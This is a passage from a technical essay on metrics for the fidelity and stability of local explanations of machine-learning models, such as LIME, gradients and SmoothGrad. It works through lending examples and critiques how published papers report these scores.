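| ImageNette, gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Here the choice of explainer mattered more than the training. On pictures of clothing, Integrated Gradients scored slightly lower on the adversarially trained networks (0.31 and 0.28, against 0.32), so robust training doesn't always raise the score. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) argues that gradients are more faithful for adversarially trained image models than for standard ones. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cautions that adversarial training can reduce the fidelity of explanations on other kinds of data.

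Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students to rate gradient maps of clothing and CIFAR-10 images. The students rated their agreement that they trusted the model's classification at 2.02 out of 5 for the normal networks and 3.14 for the blurred ones. On both datasets, the blurred networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. Their cleaner maps were more plausible, which led the students to place more trust in the less accurate classifier.

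An evaluator can also smooth the explanation without changing the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that smoothing in this way, as methods like Grad-CAM do, reduces faithfulness because the smoother map in effect describes a surrogate model. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead regularise the network's own sharp variations.

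In some models, the explanation and the prediction come from the same network, so training can improve the explanation without much effect on the prediction. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that produce linear weights for each input and use them to make the prediction. Suppose the correct function is x₁ + 3x₂. At the input (2, 4), the weights (7, 0) give the right answer, 14, but hide the second feature's effect. Hammer and colleagues penalise the error of each input's weights at points between that input and similar training examples. In a synthetic test, the prediction error hardly changed (0.0115 without the penalty, 0.0118 with it), but the weights for two features went from about zero to 0.66 and 0.91, close to the true effects of 0.67 and 0.90. A better score here mostly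 reflects a better explanation, whereas with ExpO the explainer stayed the same and the model changed.

### What a benchmark can compare

The Housing results show that comparing scores from different networks can misrank LIME and MAPLE. MAPLE has about half of LIME's error on both the normal network (0.066 against 0.140) and the ExpO network (0.033 against 0.057). But if one group tested MAPLE on the normal network and another tested LIME on the ExpO network, they would report errors of 0.066 and 0.057, and LIME would look slightly better.

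Testing every explainer on the same networks avoids this, but the ranking may still depend on which networks are used. On the wine data, LIME's error is two and a half times MAPLE's with the normal network, but about the same as MAPLE's with the ExpO network. A benchmark should therefore include several networks trained in different ways and report the results for each. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* does part of this by testing its method on progressively more complex networks, and finds that the method keeps its advantage.

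Comparing models by a single explainer's score is risky. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) tests text classifiers by masking the words that the explainer ranks highest, one after another. On texts that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier, BERT models generally scored higher than RoBERTa models. The paper attributes this to BERT returning to its original answer after fewer words were masked, and treats the score as a measure of sensitivity to masking rather than of interpretability.

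A difference in score may not reflect a difference in the models, even when the explainer is the same throughout. *ExpProof* (2025), which tests variants of LIME on several datasets, found the highest fidelity on the German dataset and suggests that the networks there had learned smoother decision boundaries. That may be right, but LIME could also have suited those data better for some other reason. Measuring smoothness separately, or retraining the same network to be more or less smooth, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

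## Correcting the score for the model's behaviour

Method B won the comparison of explanation methods with nine empty explanations out of ten, because the errors at the one steep input outweighed all the others. To remove that weight, Xu-Darme and colleagues measure each error relative to how far the model's output moved. They call their metric Local Relative Correctness (LRC):

$$\text{LRC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\frac{|E(x')-g(x')|}{|g(x)-g(x')|+\eta^2}\right].$$

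The numerator is the anchored surrogate's error at a neighbour, which CLE averages without normalising it. The denominator is the actual change in output plus η². Xu-Darme and colleagues describe η as a small constant for numerical stability but don't give its value.

### Relative error on a slope

Suppose first that η = 0. If a model has one feature and slope b, an attribution of 0.9b misses a tenth of the output change at every neighbour, so it scores 0.1 whether b is 0.1 or 10. The empty explanation predicts no change, so it scores 1 for any model whose output changes. Under CLE, the empty explanation's error depends on how steep the model is, so it doesn't provide a fixed reference value.

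In the earlier example, the slope is 0.1 at nine inputs and 10 at the tenth. Method A is exact at the first nine and 20% off at the tenth, while method B returns zero at the first nine and is 10% off at the tenth. The table gives each method's average over the ten inputs for several values of η².

| Score | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| CLE (mean absolute error) | 0.0100 | 0.0095 |
| LRC, η² = 0 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
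| LRC, η² = 1 | 0.0061 | 0.0075 |
| LRC, η² = 10 | 0.00094 | 0.00092 |

With η² = 0, the correction works as intended, and B's nine empty explanations count in full. With η² = 1, A scores only slightly better than B, and with η² = 10, B scores better again. The output changes by at most 1 at the steep input and by at most 0.01 at the others, so once η² is much larger than every output change, the denominator is practically constant. LRC then reduces to CLE/η², which ranks explanations exactly as CLE does. This may have happened in the published image experiment, where CLE and LRC agree to two decimals under uniform sampling, as they would if η² were close to 1 and the output hardly changed.

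η² is also in the same units as the model's output. If the lender reported its credit score in hundredths of a point, every error and every output change would be 100 times larger, and the same η² would correct far more strongly. Similarly, shrinking the neighbourhood while η² stays fixed turns LRC back into a multiple of CLE.

### Why η can't simply be tiny

Making η² negligible works in the slope examples only because they have a single feature. With several features, the mean usually becomes infinite, as a short derivation shows.

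Take a linear model and split the attribution's error into two parts,

$$s-\nabla g=c\,\nabla g+r,$$

where r is at right angles to the gradient. The number c is a proportional error, such as −0.1 if every score is 10% too small, and r collects the errors in the proportions between the scores. At a neighbour x + d, the error divided by the output change is

$$\frac{(s-\nabla g)\cdot d}{\nabla g\cdot d}=c+\frac{r\cdot d}{\nabla g\cdot d}.$$

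If d is equally likely to point in any direction, as it is with Gaussian noise or a uniform ball, the last fraction is ‖r‖/‖∇g‖ times the tangent of a random angle. This tangent follows the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the mean of its absolute value is infinite. LRC with η = 0 is therefore finite only if r = 0, that is, if s is a multiple of the gradient. The empty explanation meets this condition, with c = −1, but nearly every real attribution fails it.

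The large ratios come from neighbours where the effects of different features cancel. Suppose an attribution for the first lender is (2, −3, 1), which is correct except that the small score for the address should be 0. If income rises by 0.3, debt by 0.2 and years at the address by 0.1, the model's output doesn't change, since 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, but the explanation predicts a rise of 0.1. The absolute error is small, but the relative error is infinite because the true change is 0.

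The next table gives the exact LRC of three attributions under Gaussian noise, with η² as a multiple of the output change's standard deviation.

| η² relative to the typical output change | (0, 0, 0), empty | (1.8, −2.7, 0), all scores 10% too small | (2, −3, 1), invented address score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0079 | 0.0008 | 0.0022 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.039 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.44 |
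| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.096 | 0.83 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 1.23 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 2.45 |

As η² shrinks, the first two columns level off, but the third keeps growing by about 0.8 for every hundredfold reduction. When η is below about 0.4% of the typical output change, LRC ranks the nearly correct attribution below the empty one, even though the nearly correct one has only a thirteenth of the squared error. Besides preventing division by zero, η therefore determines the score, and readers need its value to interpret a paper's results.

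LRC can also overturn squared error's ranking of the three attributions, which is awkward. All three explain the same input, so squared error needs no correction to rank them.

Using more neighbours doesn't help when η = 0, because the average over n neighbours tends to grow with the logarithm of n instead of settling on a value.

Curvature makes the problem worse. The third lender's model curves with debt, so the surrogate built from the exact gradient has an error of ½d² when debt changes by d. At some neighbours, a change in income offsets the change in debt, so the model's output is the same as at x but the surrogate still has this error. The exact gradient's LRC is therefore infinite if η = 0, for Gaussian noise of any width.

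A sensible choice for η² is the smallest output change that would matter to the user, such as one point of credit score. Errors then count roughly in points at neighbours where the output hardly changes, and as proportions of that change where it is large. The score would still depend on η², but there would be a reason for the value chosen.

### Dividing the totals

The infinite mean disappears if the evaluator adds up the errors before dividing. With squared loss, this gives

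$$T(s)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(s\cdot d-\Delta)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\big]},$$

where Δ is again the actual output change. The denominator is the empty explanation's error, so the empty explanation scores 1, as under LRC with η = 0. If ρ is the relative error at one neighbour, T is also the average of ρ² with each neighbour weighted by Δ². A neighbour where the output barely moves can therefore no longer dominate the score.

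For a linear model whose features vary independently and equally, the width of the neighbourhood cancels:

$$T(s)=\frac{\|\nabla g-s\|^2}{\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

The attribution with the invented address score gets a corrected score of 1/13, or 0.077, and the one with every score 10% too small gets 0.01. Multiplying the model's outputs and the attribution by the same number doesn't change the corrected score. In the comparison of methods, method A averages 0.004 and method B averages 0.901.

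That result requires a separate division at each input. If the evaluator instead divides the sum of the errors over all ten inputs by the sum of the output changes, the steep input dominates both sums. The original problem then returns, with A scoring 0.040 and B scoring 0.011.

T closely resembles 1 − R². The coefficient of determination, R², is a standard measure of how well a regression fits:

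$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(g(x_i')-E(x_i')\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(g(x_i')-\bar g\big)^2}.$$

Here ḡ is the model's average output over the neighbours. R² therefore compares the explanation with the best constant prediction, as *s-LIME* (2022) notes, while T compares it with g(x), the empty explanation's prediction. If the output rises as much as it falls around x, the two constants are equal and T = 1 − R². For the lender that deducts 20 points above a debt of 8.5, the constants differ by ten points, and R² gives the explanation a worse score than T does.

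| Explanation of the lender with the threshold | Mean squared error | T | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with a free intercept | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, −13, 0), best anchored attribution | 100 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| (2, −3, 0), exact gradient | 200 | 0.73 | −0.16 |
| (0, 0, 0), empty | 273 | 1 | −0.58 |

A negative R² means that a constant would have predicted the outputs better than the surrogate did. That constant is 66, the neighbours' average score, but an anchored surrogate has to start from this applicant's score, 76. T is therefore fairer to saliency maps, while R² suits methods such as LIME that fit their own intercept.

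Both measures fail where the model is flat. A random forest's output is constant within small regions, so every neighbour may have the same output as x. The denominator is then zero, and the score is infinite for any attribution that predicts a change and undefined for the empty attribution, which correctly predicts none. Where the model is nearly flat, a tiny error can still produce a bad score. If the slope is 0.001 and the attribution gives 0.003, T is 4, although the largest error within 0.1 of x is only 0.0002. Because R² has no lower limit, a few such inputs can drag down an average. Ninety-nine inputs with an R² of 0.9 and one with −90 average to about zero. An evaluator can report the median, or count the flat inputs separately and score them by their absolute error.

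The score still depends on the model's curvature after taking the ratio. For the third lender, the exact gradient has T = 0.0006 when the neighbours have σ = 0.1 and T = 0.34 when they have σ = 3, even though the gradient is equally correct in both cases.

### Subtracting the best linear error

An evaluator who wants to remove the effect of curvature can subtract the floor, the error of the best anchored attribution s*. From the decomposition derived earlier, what remains is

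$$\text{excess}(s)=(s-s^*)^{\top}\Sigma\,(s-s^*),$$

where Σ is the average of dd^⊤. For a quadratic model with Gaussian neighbours, s* is the gradient, and the excess is σ²‖∇g − s‖².

The excess doesn't correct for steepness. In the comparison of A and B, every model is linear, so the floor is zero, the excess equals the raw squared error, and B still wins. But the evaluator can combine the two corrections by dividing the attribution's excess by the excess of the empty explanation:

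$$\text{relative excess}(s)=\frac{(s-s^*)^{\top}\Sigma\,(s-s^*)}{s^{*\top}\Sigma\,s^*}.$$

The table applies all of this to the third lender and an attribution of (2, −2.7, 0), whose debt score is 10% too small.

| σ | Mean squared error | T | Excess | Relative excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000975 | 0.0075 | 0.0009 | 0.0069 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.061 | 0.09 | 0.0069 |
| 3 | 61.56 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.0069 |

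The attribution is the same throughout, and the last column is the only one that also stays constant. A measure of the explainer alone should behave this way, though a quadratic model with Gaussian noise is the most favourable case.

When the model has a jump or a kink near x, subtracting the floor removes only part of the model's influence on the score, because the best attribution also changes. For the lender with the threshold, s* is (2, −13, 0), and the exact gradient has a relative excess of 100/173, or 0.58. This excess is a mistake only if the user wants a summary of the neighbourhood instead of the slope at x, and correcting the score cannot determine which of the two an explanation should give.

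The relative excess also fails when s* = 0. This happens in flat regions and at the top of a symmetric peak, where the output falls equally in every direction and no linear explanation does better than the empty one.

The floor is hard to estimate, even with more neighbours than features. If the evaluator fits p scores to n neighbours and measures the error on those same neighbours, the estimate is too low by a fraction of roughly p/n, which is about a quarter with 13 features and 50 neighbours. Measuring the fitted function's error on fresh neighbours makes the estimate too high. For images, the evaluator can't make the correction without grouping pixels into patches.

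The floor must also come from the same kind of surrogate as the explanation. For the lender with the threshold, the free-intercept regression has an error of 0 and the anchored floor is 100, so measuring the regression against that floor would give an excess of −100.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) ran into a related problem with a global metric in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They turn each explanation into a predictor by adding up one curve per feature, then compute its R² against the model on held-out data. Their reference for how well any such sum could do uses partial dependence curves, which show the model's average prediction as one feature varies. They prove that no other sum can do better if the features are independent, but on real data, 48% of the results for other explanation methods beat this reference. A least-squares floor for CLE avoids this problem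 even if the features are correlated, because it minimises exactly the error that the metric measures, on the same distribution.

### What recent papers report

Papers on local explanations share no standard correction, and many use none. Shanklin and colleagues (2026) restate infidelity as a raw squared error with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses the mean squared error for regression. Koriche and colleagues divide the squared error by four, the square of the difference between the highest and lowest possible outputs. This makes scores comparable between models with different output scales, but it still penalizes explanations more in steep regions than in flat ones.

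*Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports the root mean squared error (RMSE) between predicted probabilities at six neighbourhood widths. For a simple probabilistic classifier on the Wine data, LIME's error rises from 0.009 at the narrowest width to 0.652 at LIME's default width. The probabilities may hardly vary in the narrowest neighbourhood, so the empty explanation might do just as well there. At the default width, LIME did worse than a constant guess of 0.5, which can't miss a probability by more than 0.5. Readers can infer this from the reported error alone only because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the error exceeds 0.5.

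The paper's main result, an average 32% reduction in error compared with another explainer, is less affected by variation in the model's output. Both methods are tested on the same neighbours of each input, so this variation cancels from the ratio of their errors.

Hammer and colleagues also use a ratio, but to compare two networks. They divide the infidelity of the network trained without their penalty on unfaithful weights by the sum of both networks' infidelities. The result is 0.5 if the penalty changes nothing and 1 if it removes all the error. They report mostly 0.98 to 0.99, which means that infidelity with the penalty was about 1% to 2% of its level without it. Since the two networks may differ in steepness and curvature, the ratio doesn't show how much of the drop came from better weights and how much from a model that is easier to predict.

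R² is the most common relative score. In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) use it to evaluate an explainer that concentrates on the decision boundary. Their method draws points near x, uses one adversarial attack to push each point just across the boundary and another to push it back, and fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs. They tested it on three kinds of neural network for each of six datasets. The best of its four variants had a higher R² than every competing method in 16 of the 18 cases. The leading variant averaged 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME.

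But Khadka and colleagues drew each competing method's test points from that method's own neighbourhood, so the errors in the numerator and the variation in the denominator were measured over different regions for different methods. The choice of region can change the score a great deal. For the third lender, the exact gradient's R² falls from above 0.999 at σ = 0.1 to about 0.61 at σ = 3, even though the explanation is the same. ABLE sampled within a radius of 0.2 on standardised features, while LIME typically samples much more widely. This difference may well account for part of ABLE's lead, but the published scores don't show how much. Testing every method on the same set of neighbours would have avoided the problem.

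*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* shows how much a model's curvature can lower a linear explanation's R². It explains neural networks of increasing depth with a linear function, a decision tree and a decision tree with smoothed splits. Once the network has three or more hidden layers, the linear function's R² often drops below 0.2. On California Housing, the linear function's R² is 0.297 and the smoothed tree's is 0.960. LIME chose the linear function by least squares, so different coefficients would probably not have raised its R² much. Its excess error may be close to zero, and the low R² reflects the limits of linear explanations for that network.

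This is a reason to report the floor as well as subtract it. If the floor is high, the remedy is a smaller neighbourhood or a different kind of explanation, such as a tree. If the excess is high, a better linear explainer would help.

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) reports both kinds of score, giving several versions of R² alongside weighted squared and absolute errors. This requires no extra model runs, because all of them use the same model outputs.

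### When the uncorrected error is the right number

A good objection to all these corrections is that a model's instability near x is a fact about the model, and a person who acts on the explanation will suffer from it. Suppose the lender with the threshold requires a score of 60, and the applicant, whose score is 76, wants to borrow another thousand. The best anchored attribution, (2, −13, 0), predicts a score of 63, which would pass, but the model returns 53 and the lender refuses the loan. The attribution's relative excess is zero even though it misled the applicant.

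Xu-Darme and colleagues want to make the metric less sensitive to the model. This is a sound aim for comparing explanation methods, but it removes the information about the model that someone needs when deciding whether to trust a single explanation.

The disagreement goes away once we separate two questions. To judge whether the explanation can be relied on here, a user needs the absolute error, in units of the output, with the floor left in. A developer who wants to know whether the explainer did well given this model needs the relative excess instead. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions, as in the lenders example.

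| Model and explanation | Typical error (RMSE), in points | Relative excess |
|---|---|---|
| First lender with slopes divided by ten, empty explanation | 0.36 | 1 |
| First lender with slopes multiplied by ten, every score 10% too small | 3.6 | 0.01 |
| Lender with the threshold, best anchored attribution | 10 | 0 |
| Lender with the threshold, exact gradient | 14 | 0.58 |

Although the explainer found nothing in the first row, a user who concludes that small changes won't move the score is right to within a fraction of a point. No linear explainer could have done better in the third row, but the user should not rely on the result.

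R² is a poor answer to the user's question. A low R² shows that an explanation accounts for little of the variation, but whether the unexplained part matters depends on how large that variation is. The empty explanation in the first row has an R² of exactly 0 and the smallest error in the table, while the explanation in the second row has an R² of 0.99 and a typical error ten times larger. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which studies LIME explanations of document images, interprets an R² close to 0 as a sign that the explanation misses the local behaviour and is therefore unreliable, but the first row shows that such an explanation can still have a small error.

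Even the absolute error can hide rare failures, because it is an average. If one neighbour in a hundred crosses the lender's threshold, the exact gradient predicts the other 99 scores correctly and is off by 20 points on that one, which gives an RMSE of only 2 points. For a user with a decision at stake, it is more useful to report the largest error found, or the share of neighbours whose predicted and actual scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark.

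## The same problem in stability metrics

A stability metric compares explanations with each other instead of with the model. The evaluator explains x and some inputs close to x, then measures how much the scores differ. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give two reasons to want small differences. An explanation meant to hold around an input should stay roughly the same there, and a simplified model can stand in for the complex one nearby only if it doesn't keep changing.

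Their metric, which Xu-Darme and colleagues abbreviate to LIP, is the largest change in the explanation per unit of distance. With s(x) for the attribution at x,

$$\text{LIP}(x)=\max_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|s(x+d)-s(x)\|}{\|d\|}.$$

Lower values mean a more stable explanation. LIP takes a maximum, so the evaluator has to search for the worst neighbour and compute a new explanation for every candidate. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set ε to 0.1 and searched with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to pick each new candidate. They allowed 200 tries per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP because those methods are slow. For categorical data, where small continuous changes mean little, they took the maximum over real test inputs within ε of x.

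Yeh and colleagues use a close relative called max-sensitivity, which leaves out the division:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|d\|\le r}\|s(x+d)-s(x)\|.$$

Max-sensitivity is never more than r times the LIP for the same radius. The two differ most for networks with kinks. The function max(0, 10x) from earlier has a slope of 0 at x = −0.02 and a slope of 10 just past zero. The gradient changes by 10 over a distance of barely more than 0.02, so the LIP is 500. From x = −0.0002 the LIP would be 50,000, while the max-sensitivity is 10 in both cases. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because it stays finite as long as the scores do.

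### How the model gets into the score

For a quadratic model, the gradient changes by Hd when the input moves by d, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The LIP of the exact gradient is therefore the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, whatever the radius. For the third lender, whose score curves with debt, this is 1. If the curvature were ten times stronger, LIP would be 10, although the explanation would be just as correct. H also determines the CLE floor, which no anchored attribution can score below, whereas an attribution can avoid the LIP penalty by ignoring the model.

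Returning the attribution (1, 1, 1) for every applicant gives a LIP of 0. Xu-Darme and colleagues object to the metric because it can favour a constant map over a correct explanation of an unstable model. Yeh and colleagues likewise note that a constant explanation always minimises their own measure.

Only curvature raises the LIP of a gradient, but steepness also raises the LIP of contributions. For the first lender, whose model is linear, the contributions from a baseline of zero are 2 × income and −3 × debt. They change whenever income or debt does, and their LIP is 3. Multiplying the lender's slopes by ten would raise it to 30. The gradient of the same model has a LIP of 0, so the difference in LIP between the two methods reflects their units more than their stability.

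Two theoretical results also link the stability of explanations to the model being explained. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) relates the probability that an explainer gives similar explanations for similar inputs to the probability that the model is smooth around those inputs. It concludes that locally smooth models make stable explanations more likely. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) bounds how quickly explanations from SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME can change as the input changes. The bound is proportional to the model's largest gradient and inversely proportional to the width of the noise.

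Training a model differently can change its scores even when the explainer stays the same. Yeh and colleagues computed gradients (multiplied by the input) for an ordinary digit classifier and for an adversarially trained one. Max-sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Some of the fall in sensitivity may only reflect smaller gradients, because the explanations probably weren't scaled to unit length. Yeh and colleagues describe scaling them, but two vectors of unit length can't differ by more than 2, which is less than the 2.32 reported.

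### Should an explanation be steadier than the model?

One example in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is a pair of dog photographs that look the same to the eye. An image classifier gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, yet the gradient maps were very different. They present this as a failure of the explanation, but two inputs can have the same output and different gradients. If the software computed both gradients correctly, both maps were right about the effect of tiny changes, and they differed because the network's gradient differed between the two photographs.

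Their results for LIME are harder to excuse. They found LIME and SHAP more prone to instability than gradient-based methods, even though the smaller search budget made finding a bad neighbour less likely. LIME samples randomly, so it can also return different scores for the same input unless the evaluator fixes the random seed. Dividing the difference between those scores by a tiny distance gives a very large LIP that is unrelated to the model's curvature.

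Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't, and they think it depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model wants to know exactly what affected the output, including any background noise the model picked up. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the features the model uses consistently, and for that purpose Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would require the explanation to be at least as stable as the model, perhaps more so.

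This is a fair defence of stability as a goal, but not of LIP as a score, because (1, 1, 1) is useless for either purpose. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) also treats very small values as a fault, because they suggest that the explanation isn't responsive enough. That helps only if one knows what value to expect. The right value for a gradient is 0 for a linear model and 1 for the third lender. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that no single value is ideal.

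The most stable explanation method can be less accurate than a less stable one. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested three methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough to supply their own reference scores. LIME was the least robust of the three but also the most accurate by two measures of similarity to the reference scores. SHAP had the best LIP, so a user choosing by LIP would have picked it over the more accurate LIME. The LIP maxima are rough, though, because each neighbourhood held only three noisy points.

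### Dividing by the model's change

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, make the same criticism of LIP as Xu-Darme and colleagues, that it assumes the model behaves similarly on similar inputs. They argue that where the model behaves differently, the explanation should change too. They propose three relative stability metrics. For each, the evaluator divides the change in every score by that score's original value, takes the length of the resulting vector, and divides that length by a measure of how much something else has changed. The metric is the largest such ratio over neighbours with the same predicted class, and a high value means an unstable explanation.

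| Metric | What the explanation's percentage change is divided by |
|---|---|
| Relative Input Stability (RIS) | Percentage change in the input |
| Relative Representation Stability (RRS) | Percentage change in the model's internal representation, such as a hidden layer |
| Relative Output Stability (ROS) | Absolute change in the model's logits (its raw outputs before they become probabilities) |

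A small constant keeps each divisor away from zero.

Apart from the condition on the predicted class, RIS doesn't account for the model's behaviour, so the complaint still applies. Because RIS uses percentage changes, it can compare methods with different scales, which LIP can't. But percentages exaggerate small changes in scores near 0. A change in the address score from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as 100% and outweighs a 10% change in the debt score. If a score is exactly 0, as in the attribution (2, −3, 0), the percentage change is undefined.

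None of the three metrics penalizes the constant explanation. Its scores (1, 1, 1) never change, so the numerator is 0, and RIS, RRS and ROS are all 0.

ROS does take the model into account, but it uses the change in output, which depends on the model's steepness as well as its curvature. The gradient changes only because of curvature. Suppose a model with one feature, g(x) = bx + ½x², is explained at x = 0 by its exact gradient, with neighbours up to 0.1 away. If b = 1, the worst neighbour changes the gradient by 10% and the output by 0.095, so ROS is 1.05. If b = 10, the changes are 1% and 0.995, so ROS is 0.01. The curvature is the same and both explanations are exact, yet ROS rates the second as about a hundred times more stable. LIP is 1 for both. Because ROS uses the absolute change in output, reporting the output in units a hundred times smaller would also divide the score by a hundred.

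With several features, ROS has the same weakness as LRC. For the third lender, raising debt by 0.1 and income by 0.1525 changes the debt score by 3.3%, but the two changes cancel in the output, so only the small constant in the denominator limits the ratio. The problem is worse for ROS because it takes the worst neighbour instead of averaging over neighbours as LRC does. The more neighbours the evaluator tries, the more likely one is to land near such a cancellation.

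RRS is less affected by this, since the activations of a whole layer seldom stay the same when the input changes. But the experiments used the first hidden layer before its ReLU as the representation, which is a linear function of the input. A given displacement changes this representation by the same amount whether or not a unit switches on or off, even though only switching changes the slopes of the logits in a network with one hidden layer. RRS in these experiments is therefore closer to RIS with differently weighted features than to a measure of how much the model's behaviour changed.

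### The bounds and the experiment

Agarwal and colleagues link the three metrics by two inequalities:

$$\text{RIS}<\lambda_1L_1\,\text{RRS},\qquad \text{RRS}<\lambda_2L_2\,\text{ROS}.$$

L₁ is the largest factor by which the first layer can stretch a change in the input, and L₂ is the same factor for the output layer. The λs convert between absolute and percentage changes. λ₁ is the length of the hidden representation divided by the length of the input, and λ₂ is the length of the hidden representation. The idea is that the first layer can't change by more than L₁ times the change in the input, so an explanation that is stable relative to the layer must also be stable relative to the input.

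That holds for absolute changes. The step to percentages relies on the length of a change being equal to the length of the vector times the length of its percentage change, which isn't true when each entry is divided by its own value. Suppose the input is (100, 100), the layer subtracts 99 from the first entry to give (1, 100), and the explanation reacts only to the first entry. Moving that entry by 1 changes the input by 1% and the layer by 100%. RIS is then 100 times RRS, but the inequality requires it to be below 0.71 times RRS. So the bounds don't always hold, though Agarwal and colleagues found no violations in their data. Their computed limits for RIS were on average 233% above the measured values.

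They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of three tabular datasets: German Credit (1,000 bank clients), COMPAS (18,876 defendants) and Adult (48,842 people, whose income the models predict). They explained 100 test points per dataset and 50 perturbed copies of each point, made by adding noise of 0.05 to continuous features and occasionally changing binary ones. The seven explanation methods were gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and random scores as a control.

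No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the metrics that involve the model, and outperformed the others by 12.7% on average. The median RIS was lower than the median RRS and ROS for every method, but these values aren't comparable because each metric uses a different divisor.

SmoothGrad's win was to be expected, because it averaged gradients over noise of 0.05, the same setting used to produce the perturbed copies, so the averages at x and at a copy came from largely overlapping regions. Random scores were also a weak control for testing the metrics, since they are maximally unstable and any reasonable metric will rank them last. A constant explanation would have been a harder test, and it would have beaten all seven methods.

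### LSS compares predictions instead of scores

Xu-Darme and colleagues take a different route to a corrected metric, which they call Local Surrogate Stability (LSS). They hold that an explanation should be similar where the model's behaviour is similar, and they test this through the anchored surrogates. The evaluator builds one surrogate at x and another at a neighbour x', has both predict the output at the midpoint m, and divides their disagreement by the distance between x and x':

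$$\text{LSS}(x)=\max_{\|d\|<\varepsilon}\frac{|E_x(m)-E_{x'}(m)|}{\|d\|},\qquad m=x+\tfrac12d.$$

A short derivation shows what this measures. The midpoint is half a displacement forwards from x and half a displacement back from x', so

$$E_x(m)=g(x)+\tfrac12s(x)\cdot d,\qquad E_{x'}(m)=g(x')-\tfrac12s(x')\cdot d.$$

Subtracting gives

$$|E_x(m)-E_{x'}(m)|=\Big|\tfrac12\big(s(x)+s(x')\big)\cdot d-\big(g(x')-g(x)\big)\Big|.$$

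The first term on the right predicts the output change from the average of the two attributions, and the second is the actual change. If the attributions are gradients, the prediction uses the trapezoid rule, which estimates a total change from the slopes at the two ends of an interval. LSS is therefore the largest error of this prediction per unit of distance. Despite its name, it measures correctness, and it is similar to CLE but uses two explanations instead of one.

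The third lender's model can serve as a test. It gives the applicant, who has a debt of 8, a score of 76. At a debt of 10, the score is 76 − 6 − 2 = 68, and the slope for debt changes from −3 to −5. The midpoint between the two debts is 9.

| Explanation | Change in scores per unit of distance | Prediction at debt 9 from x | Prediction at debt 9 from x' | Disagreement per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
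| Exact gradient at each input | 1 | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| (2, −3, 0) everywhere | 0 | 73 | 71 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) everywhere | 0 | 76 | 68 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1) everywhere | 0 | 77 | 67 | 5 |

The exact gradient is the worst of the four by the second column, which is the quantity LIP maximises, but the best by the last column. The trapezoid rule is exact whenever the slope changes at a constant rate, so the exact gradient of any quadratic model has an LSS of 0 at every radius. The two surrogates agree at a debt of 9 because both are wrong by the same half a point: the model's actual output there is 72.5.

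For a constant explanation, the average of the two attributions is the attribution itself, and the disagreement at each neighbour equals the explanation's CLE error there. The constant explanation rightly scores badly because it mispredicts the model.

LSS can also miss real instability. Suppose a linear model has a slope of 2, and a method returns 3 at x and 1 at every neighbour. The average of 3 and 1 is 2, so LSS at x is 0, although the explanation is wrong everywhere and jumps as soon as the input moves away from x. An evaluator would catch this by also computing LSS at the neighbours, where the average of two scores of 1 predicts half the true change.

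LSS only partly corrects for curvature when the model has kinks. For max(0, 10x) at x = −0.02, with neighbours up to 0.1 away, the exact gradient has an LSS of 5, while a constant slope of 4 has an LSS of 4. LSS doesn't correct for steepness at all. For a linear model with one feature, an attribution that is 10% too small has an LSS of 0.1 times the slope, so inputs where the model is steep count for more, as they do under CLE. Dividing LSS by the output change would fix this, but would introduce the same cancellation problems as LRC. LIP and LSS rank explanation methods quite differently on photographs, as the next section shows.

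### When smoothing improves both

A constant map has perfect stability and no value, but Yeh and colleagues show that an explanation can become more stable without becoming less correct. They replace an explanation with its average over nearby inputs, which for gradients is SmoothGrad, and prove that the smoothed explanation's max-sensitivity is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original in that region.

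Their theorem about infidelity has more conditions. The smoothed explanation's infidelity is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

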